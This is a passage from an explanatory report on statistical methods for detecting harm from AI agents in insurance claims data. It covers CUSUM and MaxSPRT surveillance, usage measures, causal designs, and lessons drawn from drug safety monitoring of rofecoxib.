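1. The analyst chooses a baseline frequency, 2%, and the smallest frequency worth detecting, 2.4%.
2. Each policy-year with a claim adds ln(0.024 / 0.020) = 0.182 to a running total, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each policy-year without one subtracts ln(0.980 / 0.976) = 0.0041.
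3. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero.
4. If the total reaches a chosen threshold, the chart raises an alarm.

One claim raises the total by as much as about 45 claim-free policy-years lower it. At the baseline frequency there are 49 claim-free years for every claim, so the total tends to fall back to zero. At 2.4% there are only about 41, so it tends to rise. Without the reset, a long run of good results would push the total below zero, and a later deterioration would not be visible until the total had risen back to zero.

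A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. In the book of 196,000 policies, if claims arrived as soon as the mistakes happened, a threshold of 3 would detect the agent's effect after about seven months on average, by a standard approximation. It would also produce a false alarm about once every five years. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce false alarms to about one every 43 years, but detection would take about 13 months.

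Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) simulated the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection for a maternity unit in Bristol in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*. They wanted to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn was in poor condition five minutes after birth. For first-time mothers, raising the alarm threshold from 1 to 1.5 increased the average gap between false alarms from 1,730 deliveries to 4,420, but it also increased the average delay before detecting a real rise from 710 deliveries to 1,300. They chose the lower threshold because they thought missing a real deterioration would be worse than investigating a false alarm.

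### Testing without guessing the size of the harm

To use a CUSUM, the analyst has to choose in advance what size of rise to look for. The same is true of an older method, the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Lieu and colleagues point out that a poor guess can delay the alarm or prevent it. They used a newer version, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which tests only whether the relative risk is above 1.

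At each look, the analyst compares c, the number of events observed so far, with m, the number expected at the baseline rate. The relative risk that best fits the data is simply c/m. The test statistic is the logarithm of how much more probable the observed count would be at that relative risk than at a relative risk of 1. For a Poisson count it simplifies to

m − c + c·ln(c/m)

when c is greater than m, and it is zero otherwise.

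After a year, the users in the book of 196,000 policies would file about 235 claims with the agent's effect, compared with 196 expected without it. The statistic is 196 − 235 + 235 × ln(235/196) = 3.65, so the observed count is about 38 times as probable at a relative risk of 1.2 as it is if the agent has no effect.

Whether 3.65 is high enough depends on how long the monitoring could last. The analyst sets a maximum length beforehand, measured in expected events, and then finds the threshold that gives a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. Schuemie and colleagues describe doing this by simulating a million histories without harm, recording the highest value the statistic reaches in each, and choosing the threshold that only 5% of those values exceed. Kulldorff and Silva (2017) calculated exact thresholds in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum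 Events to Signal*. The threshold rises from 3.63 for a maximum of 20 expected events to 4.07 for a maximum of 200, because longer monitoring creates more opportunities for a false alarm.

So 235 claims would not raise an alarm. The insurer would need 238 because it can check the count every day. A single test at the end of the year would have required only 224.

In return, alarms for larger harms come sooner. For a relative risk of 1.5, the simple formula requires about 31 expected events. Kulldorff and Silva found that MaxSPRT needs a maximum of about 50 expected events to reach 80% power, but when it raises an alarm, it does so after 20 on average. They also recommend requiring at least three to six events before an alarm. This prevents one early case from triggering an alarm. It also removes some false alarms, so the analyst can lower the threshold for later ones. With a minimum of four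 events and a maximum of 200 expected events, the threshold falls to 3.80, and 236 claims would be enough.

Lieu and colleagues' vaccine data show how the statistic behaves with very few events. In week 12 of their study, one vaccinated adolescent developed a low platelet count, against 0.083 cases expected, and the statistic jumped to 1.58. No more cases appeared for the rest of the year, so it fell to 0.63. By week 106 there had been two cases against 0.73 expected, and the statistic was 0.74, far below the alarm threshold of 2.86. If both cases had occurred by week 12, the statistic would have reached 4.45 and triggered an alarm.

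MaxSPRT is still in use, and *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests of this kind. OHDSI (2024), a network of health-data researchers, called its need for a fixed analysis plan "very inconvenient". That requirement could be a nuisance with AI agents, since nobody knows how quickly firms will adopt them or how often developers will change them. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the Poisson version also treats the baseline as known without error. In addition, some recorded events later turn out not to be real, and insurers have the same problem when they reclassify a claim or find it invalid.

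The choice of baseline can affect the number of false alarms more than repeated testing does. Schuemie and colleagues tested data on the 2009 swine flu vaccine for dozens of conditions that it could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe, so that any alarm would be false. When they compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year and checked the data monthly without correction, 28% of the conditions raised an alarm. MaxSPRT, which corrects for repeated testing, reduced this only to 18.3%. When they also widened the thresholds to allow for the typical bias across these conditions, the rate fell to 5.4%. Comparing vaccinated people with themselves at other times gave a rate of 4.3% without either correction.

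### Watching thousands of categories

The calculation so far assumes that the analyst knows which claims to count. Someone looking for unexpected harm would probably sort claims by cause, industry and region, and watch every combination. With 1,000 categories and no harm in any of them, the 5% test would raise about 50 false alarms a year, half of them for apparent increases. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the analyst could divide the 5% by 1,000. This raises the alarm threshold from 1.96 to about 4.06 standard deviations and the constant in the formula from 7.84 to 24, so each category needs about three times as many claims.

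Narrow categories can still be useful because they reduce dilution. Suppose all the bookkeeping agent's extra claims fall under one cause code, which normally accounts for a tenth of claims. The frequency of these claims triples among the agent's users, from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the total under that code rises by 10%. An analyst who knew which code to watch would need 784 expected claims under it, or 392,000 policy-years, even without a usage flag. An analyst who had to search 1,000 codes would need about 1.2 million policy-years, still less than a third of the original 3.92 million. This works only if claims handlers use the code consistently.

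Researchers at Imperial College London run such a system at scale for English hospitals. They use CUSUMs to track deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, for a total of more than 16,000 charts. They set the thresholds so that each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. That still produces about 17 false alarms a year across all the charts, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018). Chance alone could explain 49 of the 255 alerts over roughly three years.

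Death rates fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert. Cecil and colleagues warn that some of this fall may be regression to the mean, because alerts tend to occur when a count is unusually high by chance, and such a count would probably fall anyway. An insurer that changed its rules for AI agents after an alert could easily credit the new rules with a fall that was partly due to chance.

A companion study, *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018), followed up 154 alerts that the regulator had investigated. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of cases and coding problems in 50%, and thought failings might have affected patients in 25%. The 25% figure is probably the most informative, because a hospital that rereads two dozen sets of notes will often find something to improve even without an alert.

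The most famous use of a CUSUM involves Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, mostly elderly women, over more than two decades. Most of the deaths looked natural. Spiegelhalter and Best report that a CUSUM could in theory have identified him at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest, but nobody was collecting death rates by doctor. When researchers later applied the method to 1,009 doctors, 12 of them, including Shipman, crossed the threshold between 1993 and 1999. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

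## How can a rise in claims or deaths be tied to AI?

Knowing where patients had died helped researchers explain the other 11 doctors' high death rates. To explain a rise in bookkeeping claims, an insurer would need to know which policyholders used an AI agent, which version, and how much. Insurers and health systems seldom record any of this. Trout and colleagues cite a trade-press report that many insurance managers probably don't know how exposed they are to AI because they don't ask.

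### Four imperfect measures of use

An analyst must first choose what to measure claims against. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats this choice as part of the question rather than a later correction. Suppose an agent lets a firm process 50% more invoices, and the firm's claims per policy-year rise by 20%. Its claims per invoice have then fallen by 20%. The insurer needs the figure per policy-year to set a premium, while someone comparing agents with clerks needs the figure per invoice.

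AI developers' logs are probably the most precise measure of use. They can record each request, the model version and the number of tokens (word fragments) processed. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get this data from developers and use it in pricing, much as some motor insurers use data from devices that record driving. But the logs identify accounts, which may not match policyholders. If a firm buys its bookkeeping agent from a software company, the developer of the underlying model may see only the software company's traffic. Token counts also don't show whether the agent was paying suppliers or summarising emails.

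Spending on AI is easier to observe. Ramp, a company that handles card and bill payments for businesses, tracks what more than 85,000 American customers pay for AI. In September 2026, 55.9% of them paid for it. The median paying firm spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the top 1% spent a median of $9,567.53, so recording only whether a firm pays for AI would group together firms with very different exposures. Spending is also an unstable measure of use because prices change. Among customers whose token use Ramp tracks, token volume rose 37.1% in four weeks that autumn, but spending rose only 8.9%. Payment data also miss free tools and employees' personal accounts. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* notes that its own payment data miss custom-built systems and AI features inside other software as well.

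Surveys can include unpaid use, but their results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025, which found that about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures are compatible because most firms are small, while large firms employ most people and adopt AI more often. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". When it asked about "any of its business functions" instead, the measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026). If an analyst had divided claims by the number of AI users, the change in wording alone would have made claims per user fall by about 40%.

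Insurance application forms can help because each answer belongs to a particular policy. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes a form from Philadelphia Indemnity, an American insurer, that asks what percentage of revenue comes from "artificial intelligence software/services" and whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content. A firm whose agent pays all its invoices could truthfully answer zero to the first question and no to the second. The form doesn't meaningfully define AI, and businesses often can't see what AI their suppliers use. Answers also go out of date during the year, and Trout and colleagues say policyholders often get such forms wrong, by accident or on purpose.

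Wrong answers can remove much of the benefit of a usage flag. Suppose 5% of firms use the bookkeeping agent, which raises their claims by 20%. All of them answer yes, but so do 10% of the other firms, which think the question covers ordinary accounting software. Only about a third of the firms that answered yes are real users, so claims in that group are only about 7% higher. Detecting that rise would take about 570,000 policy-years, compared with 196,000 if every answer were right.

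If half of the real users answered no instead, the rise among firms that answered yes would still be 20%, and the insurer would need only about twice as much data. False yeses therefore weaken the comparison more than false noes while few firms use the agent. Once nearly every firm uses one, false noes become the bigger problem, because they fill the small comparison group with users.

### Separating the trend in harm from the trend in use

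Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for cases where analysts have only a rough idea of harm and use. It starts with a fixed-format question that names the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the bookkeeping agent, the question might be "Among insured US accounting firms that let AI agents handle clients' invoices, how many claims for bookkeeping errors arise per calendar year?" To write this question, the analyst has to decide, for example, whether a firm that checks every invoice by hand still counts.

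The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. A direct count from an authoritative source is best. Without one, the analyst can combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. Mengesha and colleagues regard abstention as a finding because it identifies missing data.

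Dividing growth in harm by growth in exposure gives the trend in harm per unit of exposure. The case falls into one of four trajectories, depending on the two trends.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

One example is self-driving vehicles on US roads. A federal regulator recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a 1.9-fold increase, while mileage rose about 3.3-fold, from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5, which makes the trajectory "mitigating" even though the number of crashes rose.

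The 2025 mileage is the weak part of this estimate. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone would give about 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the estimate shows a decline with either share.

To show the uncertainty in its results, the analysis repeatedly draws harm and exposure from plausible ranges and counts how often each trajectory results. The vehicles were classified as mitigating in 91% of draws, compared with 59% for chatbot conversations about self-harm. Changes of less than about 5% count as unclassifiable.

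They could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms at all. In annual breach reports from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while those at financial organisations of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300. No source they found showed how many of these breaches involved AI.

Comparing two periods cancels any bias that stays constant, but AI could change the share of harm that leads to claims. The comparison also can't identify a cause. For example, crashes per mile could fall because companies sent their vehicles to easier roads. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and developers' data for harm that never reaches an incident report.

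### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues wanted a measure for AI like deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic about misuse of their systems. Their usage index averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on AI models, with spending given double weight. Each series is measured relative to its 2023 level where data exist.

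They report that from 2023 to 2025 incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in total. The figures in their appendix support this. Incidents rose to 3.77 times their 2023 level and usage to 19.26 times, which is annual growth of 94% (√3.77 − 1) and 339% (√19.26 − 1). Incidents per unit of use fell to 0.196 of their 2023 level (3.77 / 19.26), a drop of 80.4%.

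The ratio still falls when any one series is left out, ending at between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. But Trout and colleagues warn that three annual figures are too few to establish a statistically significant trend, and several series lack data for 2023. The incident index mixes actual harm with blocked misuse and unproven allegations, and the usage index mostly reflects consumers, although their report is about businesses. They also suspect that the AI Incident Database misses more incidents as AI failures become routine, which would exaggerate the fall.

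Their only comparison within one company shows much less progress. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's reports and moderation actions rose 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so reports and actions per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection of misuse could explain some of the difference, because it would increase moderation actions.

There is also direct evidence that media-based incident counts can be poor measures of harm. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised it to no more than 0.199.

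The index counts only events that somebody has already connected with AI, which is a more basic problem for detecting diffuse harm. If unnoticed bookkeeping errors had grown as fast as the use of agents, the ratio would still have fallen by 80%.

### Comparisons that could show a cause

None of these trends shows how many claims there would have been without AI. Researchers can try to estimate that number with several research designs, but each depends on an assumption that could be false.

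Firms adopt agents at different times, so an insurer can compare the change in claims at firms that have just adopted one with the change at firms that haven't yet. Statisticians call this *difference-in-differences*. Suppose adopters' claims rise from 1.8 to 2.3 per 100 policy-years, while other firms' claims rise from 2.2 to 2.4. The adopters' rate rose by 0.5 and the other firms' by 0.2, which suggests that the agent added 0.3 claims per 100 policy-years. Comparing only the later rates would miss this increase, because the adopters still claim less often.

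This design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the agent. The insurer can partly check this by comparing their trends in the years before anyone adopted one. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Code* that when adoption is gradual, early adopters experience the effect for longer, so averaging across all adopters can bias the result.

An insurer could also look for a dose-response relationship, in which claims rise with use of the agent. If the agent causes errors, firms that let it handle all their invoices should make more claims per invoice than firms that let it handle a quarter of them. This assumes that heavy users aren't riskier for some other reason. The agent could also cause harm that doesn't increase with use, for instance if firms that rely on it all day get better at catching its mistakes.

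For health harms, the most useful comparison may be of the same person at different times. An analyst could compare hospital visits in the weeks when somebody asked a chatbot about their medicines with visits in other weeks. This removes the effect of anything about the person that stays the same, such as their genes or a long-standing illness. It assumes that nothing else relevant changes when they use the chatbot, which is doubtful because people tend to ask about medicines when they feel ill. The harm also has to appear soon after the use that caused it. The design therefore suits a brief exposure on a known date, such as a vaccination, much better than continuous exposure, such as a bookkeeping agent that runs all year.

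Another check uses outcomes that AI could not affect. A bookkeeping agent can't cause hail, so if adopters also start making more claims for hail damage, something else has probably changed at those firms, perhaps a new manager who files claims more readily. Suppose that, relative to other firms, their claims for bookkeeping errors rise by 20% and their hail claims by 8%. Dividing 1.20 by 1.08 leaves a rise of about 11% that might be due to the agent. This assumes that whatever raised the hail claims raised bookkeeping claims by the same proportion. Schuemie and colleagues used similar reasoning when they tested whether the swine flu vaccine appeared to cause bruised toes.

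Sudden changes to an AI service come closest to an experiment, because users don't choose when they happen. In 2023, Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks. Bonabi and colleagues compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all, and found that losing access reduced productivity by 6.4%. The estimate assumes that Italian developers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others and that few got round the ban, though checks suggested that workarounds made little difference. An earlier study of the ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, compared only the four days before and after it began and found no significant overall effect on output, so the result can depend on the length of the period studied.

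*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages to estimate how relying on ChatGPT affected grades. It measured how many minutes of outage occurred while each student was working on each question. An insurer could likewise compare errors on invoices that firms processed during an outage with those on invoices processed on other days. That comparison would fail if firms left the difficult invoices until service returned.

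Developers also replace models on known dates. If a developer moved all of an agent's customers to a new model in March, and claims for losses after that date rose only among those customers, analysts would have good reason to suspect the new model. They would have to assume that nothing else affecting those customers, such as the tasks the agent was allowed to do, changed that month.

Sudden changes, such as a four-week ban on the agent, provide very little claims data. In the book of 196,000 policies, the agent's users would make 196 claims a year at the baseline rate but only about 15 in four weeks. With 15 expected claims, the insurer could reliably detect only a change of at least about 72%, so the ban would probably not reveal the agent's 20% effect. Software developers can leave traces of their work every day, but the average firm in the example makes one claim every 50 years. An analyst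 would do better to study the errors directly, if firms would share their ledgers.

### Adopters are different from other firms

Firms that use AI tend to differ from other firms in size and age. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of all US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, but 37% of those with at least 250 employees did. JPMorganChase found that newer small businesses were quicker to adopt AI than older ones. Large firms and new firms may have unusual claims records whether or not they use AI.

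An insurer can compare firms of the same size, age and industry, but some important differences won't be in its files. Suppose growth isn't recorded, and fast-growing firms make twice as many claims as others. If 30% of firms that adopt an AI agent are growing fast, compared with 10% of non-adopters, adopters will average 1.3 times the claims of a slower-growing firm and non-adopters 1.1 times. A harmless agent would then appear to raise claims by 18% (1.3 / 1.1 = 1.18).

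That is nearly as large as the real effect in the bookkeeping example. The same imbalance could not come close to explaining a tripling of claims, so this objection is much more serious for small effects, which are typical of diffuse harm. Difference-in-differences helps if the adopters were always growing faster, but not if a growth spurt made them buy an agent.

No single design fully answers the objection. An insurer would have a much better case if several designs with different weaknesses gave the same result. For example, claims might rise after adoption, rise most among heavy users, and fall when the developer fixed a known fault, while hail claims stayed flat.

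### What to compare when everyone uses AI

If every firm used an agent, there would be no non-users to compare them with. That comparison group is shrinking, but Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* seems premature in describing the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%", given its own figure of 55.9% and the much lower Census estimate.

Even if nearly every firm adopted AI, some would use it much more than others. Analysts might be able to treat a firm that spends $15.70 per employee per month almost as a non-user. They could also compare different models or versions, but that would only show whether one is worse than another. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses access through developers' interfaces. If all three companies' models made the same mistake equally often, comparing them would not reveal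 it.

Other people's AI may also affect non-users. A firm with no agent could still lose money because a supplier's agent sent it the wrong invoice. The difference in losses between users and non-users would then understate the harm from AI.

*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tested whether ChatGPT had changed how people speak by comparing each word that ChatGPT favours with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words whose earlier use had followed a similar pattern. This works only if ChatGPT hasn't affected the comparison words too, so the researchers left out close synonyms and words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or rarely. An insurer building a comparison group could similarly leave out firms that trade mainly with users of agents, but identifying those firms would again require the missing usage data.

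### Harm that AI prevents

AI may also prevent claims. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must subtract the harm that AI avoids, such as crashes that human drivers would have caused. Total claims already reflect this net effect, because they include claims for the harm AI adds, while the harm it prevents produces no claims.

Suppose typing mistakes cause 10 of the accounting firms' usual 60 claims. Agents prevent all 10 but pay forged invoices, which leads to 10 new claims. The total is still 60, so an analyst would find no effect. If the old and new claims cost the same on average, that is the right answer for someone deciding whether agents are worse than clerks overall. But the forgeries may harm different clients than the typing mistakes would have, and the developer might be able to fix the weakness if it knew about it.

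Counting claims by cause would reveal both changes if the codes were accurate. Looking at more than one kind of insurance would also help, because an agent might reduce professional liability claims while increasing cyber claims. An insurer that sold only professional liability cover would see only the reduction.

### When AI writes and processes the claims

AI can also change the number of claims without changing the amount of harm. Someone who would have given up on a complicated form can now ask a chatbot to complete it. In the invented figures for accounting claims, 60% of people with a loss worth pursuing made a claim. If chatbots raised that share to 66%, claims would rise by 10% even if agents made no more mistakes.

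Insurers' own software could also change the claims figures. A program that reads claim letters might choose "payment error" where a claims handler would have chosen "other", causing a sudden rise in claims under the first code and a fall under the second. Faster processing would bring claims into the records sooner, so recent months would look worse than the same months in earlier years. If automated checks rejected more claims, the number of paid claims would fall.

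These changes are hard to separate from harm because they may arrive at the same time as the agents, and often at the same firms. Hail claims would again be a useful comparison, since a chatbot can write one as easily as a bookkeeping claim. An insurer could also run a sample of old claim letters through its new software and count how many codes change.

The size of the claims is another clue. People who claim only because it has become easy probably have smaller losses, so easier claiming would raise the number of claims and lower their average cost. When the 2,000 accounting firms switched to agents, claims rose by 10% and their average cost fell by 10%. Easier claiming could have produced these figures even if the agents were no worse than the clerks.

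## What did health insurance claims reveal about dangerous drugs?

Drug safety researchers have a record of who used the product, which the bookkeeping insurer lacks. When a health insurer pays for a prescription, it records the drug, quantity, date and patient. If that patient later has a heart attack, the same insurer usually pays the hospital bill. *Record linkage* means joining data on who used a product to data on what happened to them. For prescription drugs, an insurer's own files make this fairly easy.

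*Pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of drugs after they go on sale, uses two methods. The older method relies on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects to regulators. Analysts using the newer method search insurance claims and medical records for harm that nobody has reported. Researchers have been able to compare the two in the case of the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004.

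### Comparing reports with other reports

Like other incident reports, voluntary reports of side effects lack a denominator, which here is the number of people who took the drug. Analysts partly avoid this problem by comparing proportions. The National Academies' *Emerging Safety Science* explains the method using a hypothetical drug X that might cause strokes. Analysts calculate strokes as a share of all reports about drug X, then compare that with strokes as a share of all reports about other drugs.

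| | Drug X | All other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of stroke | 30 | 2,000 |
| Reports of anything else | 970 | 198,000 |
| All reports | 1,000 | 200,000 |

Strokes make up 3% of the reports about drug X and 1% of the reports about other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives a *proportional reporting ratio* of 3. Under a common rule, a ratio of 2 or more counts as a signal if there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation.

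The ratio can be calculated without sales figures. If twice as many people took drug X, reports of every kind about it would roughly double and the ratio would stay at 3. But the method works only if doctors are about as likely to report a stroke as any other event. Suppose they blamed other causes for 25 of the 30 strokes and reported only five. The ratio would fall to about 0.5, and drug X would seem to protect people from strokes. Publicity can also hide a signal. If news stories about nausea led to another 2,000 reports about drug X, strokes would fall to 1% of its reports and the ratio to 1.

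### Why doctors did not report the heart attacks

Rofecoxib caused heart attacks, the kind of harm this method handles worst. Heart attacks are common, and the people who took the drug were often old and already at risk. In Western Australia in 2000, 68.8% of patients aged 65 or over who received arthritis drugs also received drugs for cardiovascular disease, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*. If a 74-year-old with arthritis and high blood pressure had a heart attack, the doctor could explain it without suspecting the new painkiller.

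Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, checked when reports of heart attacks with rofecoxib as the suspected cause reached the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, which held more than nine million reports by 2010. The first arrived in late 2003, more than four years after the drug's approval. A cautious version of the reporting ratio crossed the alarm threshold in the last quarter of 2004, just after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

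Reports then increased sharply. The database eventually held 2,422, and 93% described heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. Patadia and colleagues attribute the surge to publicity and suspect that lawyers encouraged some of the reports. The delay may be somewhat exaggerated, because their listed search terms include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", which many doctors would have written.

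The first strong evidence that rofecoxib harmed the heart came from a randomised trial in 2000 that compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. The prevailing explanation at first was that naproxen protected the heart. Rofecoxib's label gained a warning in 2002. In September 2004, a trial in about 2,600 patients with colon polyps settled the question because it compared rofecoxib with a placebo, which could not protect the heart. Of the patients on rofecoxib, 3.5% had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug the same month, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

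### Replaying old claims

*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tested whether insurance claims could have revealed drugs' harms sooner, using historical data from nine American health plans. The researchers chose five pairs of a drug and a harm that doctors already accepted as real, and two "negative controls", pairs with no known connection. They applied MaxSPRT, the sequential test that vaccine researchers use, as if the data were arriving for the first time. The test raised an alarm for four of the five real harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and for neither of the controls.

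The detections are encouraging, but two negative controls provide little evidence about the false alarm rate. At the 18.3% rate that Schuemie and colleagues found for MaxSPRT, two harmless pairs would produce no false alarms about two times out of three.

The timing of alarms also depended on definitions. In a follow-up, *Early adverse drug event signal detection within population-based health networks*, Brown, Kulldorff and colleagues (2009) used the same seven pairs but loosened the definitions of a new user and a new illness. For example, they stopped excluding people who had an earlier outpatient diagnosis of the condition. This added only 10–20% more drug exposure and diagnoses, but alarms tended to come 10 to 16 months sooner. An analyst setting up a real monitoring system would not know in advance which definitions would work best.

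European records suggest that rofecoxib's danger could have been detected even earlier. Patadia and colleagues combined seven databases from Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark and the United Kingdom, covering about 30 million people. By the third quarter of 2000, people taking rofecoxib were having heart attacks at 4.5 times the rate of people who weren't. The calculation did not correct for other differences between the groups, and arthritis patients would have had more heart attacks than average anyway. Patadia and colleagues estimate that getting the data could have taken six months to a year.

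Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues reduced this problem in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) by studying only people who had taken rofecoxib at some point. In British family doctors' records, they found 3,218 users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. For their first comparison, they matched these patients with other users of the same age, sex and medical practice, and checked who had taken the drug recently. Current use raised the risk by 18%, and the effect became statistically significant after three years of sales.

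The second comparison used each patient as their own control. It tested whether patients were more likely to be taking rofecoxib in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. The relative risk was 1.83, and the effect was already significant after two years, when the estimate was 3.94.

That early figure is probably too high, because self-comparison can overstate risk when use of a product is growing. Suppose rofecoxib were harmless, and the share of these patients taking it rose from 10% in the earlier periods to 15% in the latest one only because it was becoming more popular. The comparison would still show a relative risk of about 1.6. Use of AI is growing quickly, so a study that compared chatbot users with their own past would have the same bias.

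Other early estimates were also much higher than later ones. The European figure fell from 4.5 to about 2 as data accumulated. In *Signal detection for recently approved products*, Zhou, Douglas and colleagues used American claims to follow adalimumab, an arthritis drug that can cause shingles, and found a significant excess of cases within nine months of launch. The relative risk started at about 6 and later settled near 2. Some of this shrinkage is probably regression to the mean, as with the hospital mortality alerts. A regulator acting on the first alarm would have been right that these drugs were harmful but could easily have overestimated the harm by a factor of two.

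Zhou and colleagues also compared the same patients at different times. Their method flagged all six outcomes they tested for adalimumab, but it missed high blood pressure and high cholesterol for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Both conditions develop slowly and are found only by testing, so the recorded date may be months or years after onset.

All of these studies looked for harms that researchers already knew about. They show that the claims files contained evidence of those harms, but not that someone at the time would have picked it out from thousands of other drug and disease combinations.

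### Two hospitals and no list of users

In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) used a method closer to the one an AI researcher would have to use today. They counted 30,603 heart attack admissions at two large Boston hospitals from January 1997 to March 2006, without linking any patient to any drug. They then checked whether admissions rose and fell with sales of rofecoxib and a similar painkiller, celecoxib.

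A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart used 1997 and 1998, before either drug was on sale, as its baseline. It first signalled in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. A sustained rise began in November 2000, and the total stayed above the threshold for 48 months, until one month after the withdrawal. While rofecoxib was on sale, the monthly rate of admissions was 18.5% higher than before and after. Adjusting for season, long-term trend and the hospitals' total admissions reduced the difference to 14%.

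The first alarm is weaker evidence than it looks. Brownstein and colleagues set the chart to give one false alarm every 50 months on average, so the chance of a false alarm within about the first year was roughly one in five. The four-year rise is much less likely to be due to chance. To check other explanations, the researchers looked at yearly admissions for appendicitis, aortic aneurysm, and pneumonia and influenza, and none of them followed the same pattern as heart attacks.

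### Could so few users cause so large a rise?

As a rough test, the dilution formula implies that total heart attacks should rise by the fraction pd, where p is the share of all heart attacks that users would have had without the drug, and d is the proportional increase in their risk from taking it.

National prescriptions for the two drugs together peaked at 52.5 million in 2001, according to Brownstein and colleagues. If each prescription lasted a month, close to the typical 28 days in the British records, about 4.4 million Americans were taking one of the drugs at any given time that year, or 1.5% of a population of 285 million. The table applies the two British estimates of relative risk for rofecoxib to both drugs.

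| Users' risk without the drug, compared with the average American | p | Rise if relative risk is 1.18 | Rise if relative risk is 1.83 | Relative risk needed for an 18.5% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 13 |
| 5 times as high | 7.7% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.4 |
| 10 times as high | 15.3% | 2.8% | 12.7% | 2.2 |

The table's middle row is already a generous estimate of the drugs' effect. In the European databases, rofecoxib users had 49 heart attacks in 5,562 person-years in 2000, or about 0.9% a year. That is roughly two and a half times the American rate of hospitalisation for heart attacks, and it includes any heart attacks that the drug caused. The table also uses the peak year, while the 18.5% is an average over more than five years. On these figures, the drugs might explain a third of the rise in Boston, unless people there took them far more often than other Americans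 did.

Another result has the same problem. Brownstein and colleagues estimate that each million prescriptions was associated with a 0.5% increase in heart attacks. Almost a million Americans a year were hospitalized with a heart attack, so that would be about 5,000 extra cases per million prescriptions, or one for every 200. At that rate, someone who renewed a monthly prescription for a year would have had a 6% chance of a heart attack caused by the drug. In the placebo trial, the extra risk, including strokes, was 1.6% over as much as three years.

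Something else probably contributed to the rise, possibly the growth of the two hospitals. Their total admissions were about 17% higher in 2000–03 than in 1997–98. Brownstein and colleagues calculated the heart attack rate by assuming that the hospitals served a steady 12.4% of the state, so if more patients were choosing them, the rate would have risen even if people's health hadn't changed. As a share of all admissions, heart attacks rose by only about 9%.

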